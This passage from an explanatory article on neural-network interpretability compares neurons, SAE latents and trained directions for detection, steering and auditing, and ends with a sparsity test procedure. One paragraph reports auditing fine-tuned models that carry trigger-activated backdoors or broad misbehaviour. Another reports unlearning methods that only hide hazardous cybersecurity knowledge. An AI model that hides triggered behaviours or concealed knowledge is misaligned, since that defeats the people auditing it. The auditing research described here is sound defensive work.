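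Clustering always produces groups, so a small number of modes means little without a comparison. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. A random direction combines thousands of neurons, so its activations should come from many unrelated circuits. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the clustering method would be a better explanation for the small number than the neurons themselves. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the top sentences for random directions also looked meaningful in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

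The study by inneratom-ai extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

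| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 92.2% figure also excludes a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than by the 92.2% figure.

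A model needs 286,000 neurons to predict every kind of text almost as well as before, but only the 200 in Arora and colleagues' circuits to choose between two verb forms. Someone investigating a specific behaviour may therefore have a manageable number of neurons to read, while someone who wants to account for everything the model does on a single token has hundreds of thousands, even if each has a perfect description.

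In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron can also look selective because of how the router sorts tokens among experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used k-sparse probes to compare neurons in experts with neurons in dense models. Consistent with inneratom-ai's finding, the expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router sent each token to a smaller fraction of the experts.

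The selectivity is still real when the model runs, because the router always sorts the tokens first. But a description such as "fires on years" may be true only of the tokens that reach the expert. The description could fail if fine-tuning changed the routing, and it is weak evidence that neurons in a dense model would be equally selective.

### Detecting and steering with neurons

Another way to evaluate a unit is to test whether it is useful for a task. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open-weight models on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, so no one had to label examples or train anything.

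The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected because a classifier can combine many neurons and adjust their weights to fit the exact definition of harm in the labels. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream.

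Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The test models included some with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger is present, and some that misbehaved widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Neurons suit this comparison well because fine-tuning leaves them in place and changes only their weights, but a new SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might have different latents even if the model had hardly changed.

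The same approach revealed a weakness in "unlearning", which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and comparing neurons before and after the training helped show how.

SAE latents have done less well in practical comparisons. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with prompting, fine-tuning, probes and steering vectors trained on labelled examples, and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Potts, a co-author, was sceptical of Cammarata's essay, so doubting neurons doesn't require confidence in SAEs. The result applies to SAEs, not to learned directions in general, since probes and trained steering vectors are also directions.

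Directions that steer well can still be misleading. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. If a direction stood for one concept, doubling its strength should produce more of that concept, not a different task. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one.

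Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary directions do, but they demonstrate that success at one strength doesn't establish what a direction means. The same applies to a neuron's output vector, especially if someone scales it far beyond the neuron's activations in normal text.

### Which unit for which purpose

Neurons are the better place to start when tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. They leave no reconstruction error, and the neuron circuits Arora and colleagues found were no larger than those built from SAE latents. Neurons are also the natural choice for comparing two versions of a model, or for searching for a behaviour without labelled examples.

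If labelled examples are available and the goal is to detect a known concept as accurately as possible, a trained classifier is usually better than a single neuron. Its direction doesn't have to match anything that functions as a unit in the model, as long as it works on new text. A single neuron is still a useful baseline, because a classifier that is only slightly more accurate may not be worth maintaining.

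For steering, the evidence gives little reason to train a vector before trying the output vectors of suitable neurons, and prompting is simpler than either. Whichever method one uses, it is worth testing several strengths and checking the effect on unrelated tasks.

A small group of neurons may be the right unit for compound words and similar features in early layers, where a single neuron responds to too many other things. SAEs remain useful for exploring concepts that nobody has thought to label, particularly if the neurons in a layer are hard to describe. Because SAEs have known weaknesses, such as latents that change between training runs, they are better for generating hypotheses than for final explanations. None of the studies compares neurons and SAE latents for all of these purposes in the same model, so these recommendations could change.

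### A test for one's own model

The following test checks whether the neurons in a model are sparse enough to study, and then whether a single neuron is enough for a particular concept. It needs access to the model's activations but not an SAE.

1. Take text similar to what the model will process in use. At every token, keep the strongest neurons in each layer, by absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. Find the smallest share that keeps the rise in loss below 2.9%, and record the number of neurons as well as the share. In a mixture-of-experts model, include any shared expert in both.
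2. Repeat this with random directions. Multiply each layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, keep the strongest coordinates, set the rest to zero and rotate back. In a mixture-of-experts model, rotate each expert separately. After a random rotation, the strongest 7.8% of coordinates contain about 38% of the vector's squared length in any large layer. If the model needs as many neurons as random directions, the neuron axes offer no advantage in sparsity.
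3. Collect passages with and without the concept, including near misses. Train probes limited to 1, 2, 4, 8 and more neurons, and one that can use the whole layer. Compare their F1-scores on text from another source.
4. If one neuron scores nearly as well as the whole layer, sample its other activations to see what else it responds to. If several neurons are necessary, check whether each has a clear job of its own, as in the footballer example, or whether only their sum makes sense. If the score keeps rising as the probe gains dozens of neurons, use the full direction.
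5. Set the chosen neurons to their average activations and measure the change in the behaviour of interest. Do the same with equally many random neurons of similar activation, and with the probe's direction. Measure the loss on unrelated text each time. If removing the direction changes the behaviour much more than removing the neurons does, with similar side effects, the neurons are missing part of the mechanism. If the effects are about equal, the neurons are the better choice, since they are easier to trace through the model and to compare with a later version of it.
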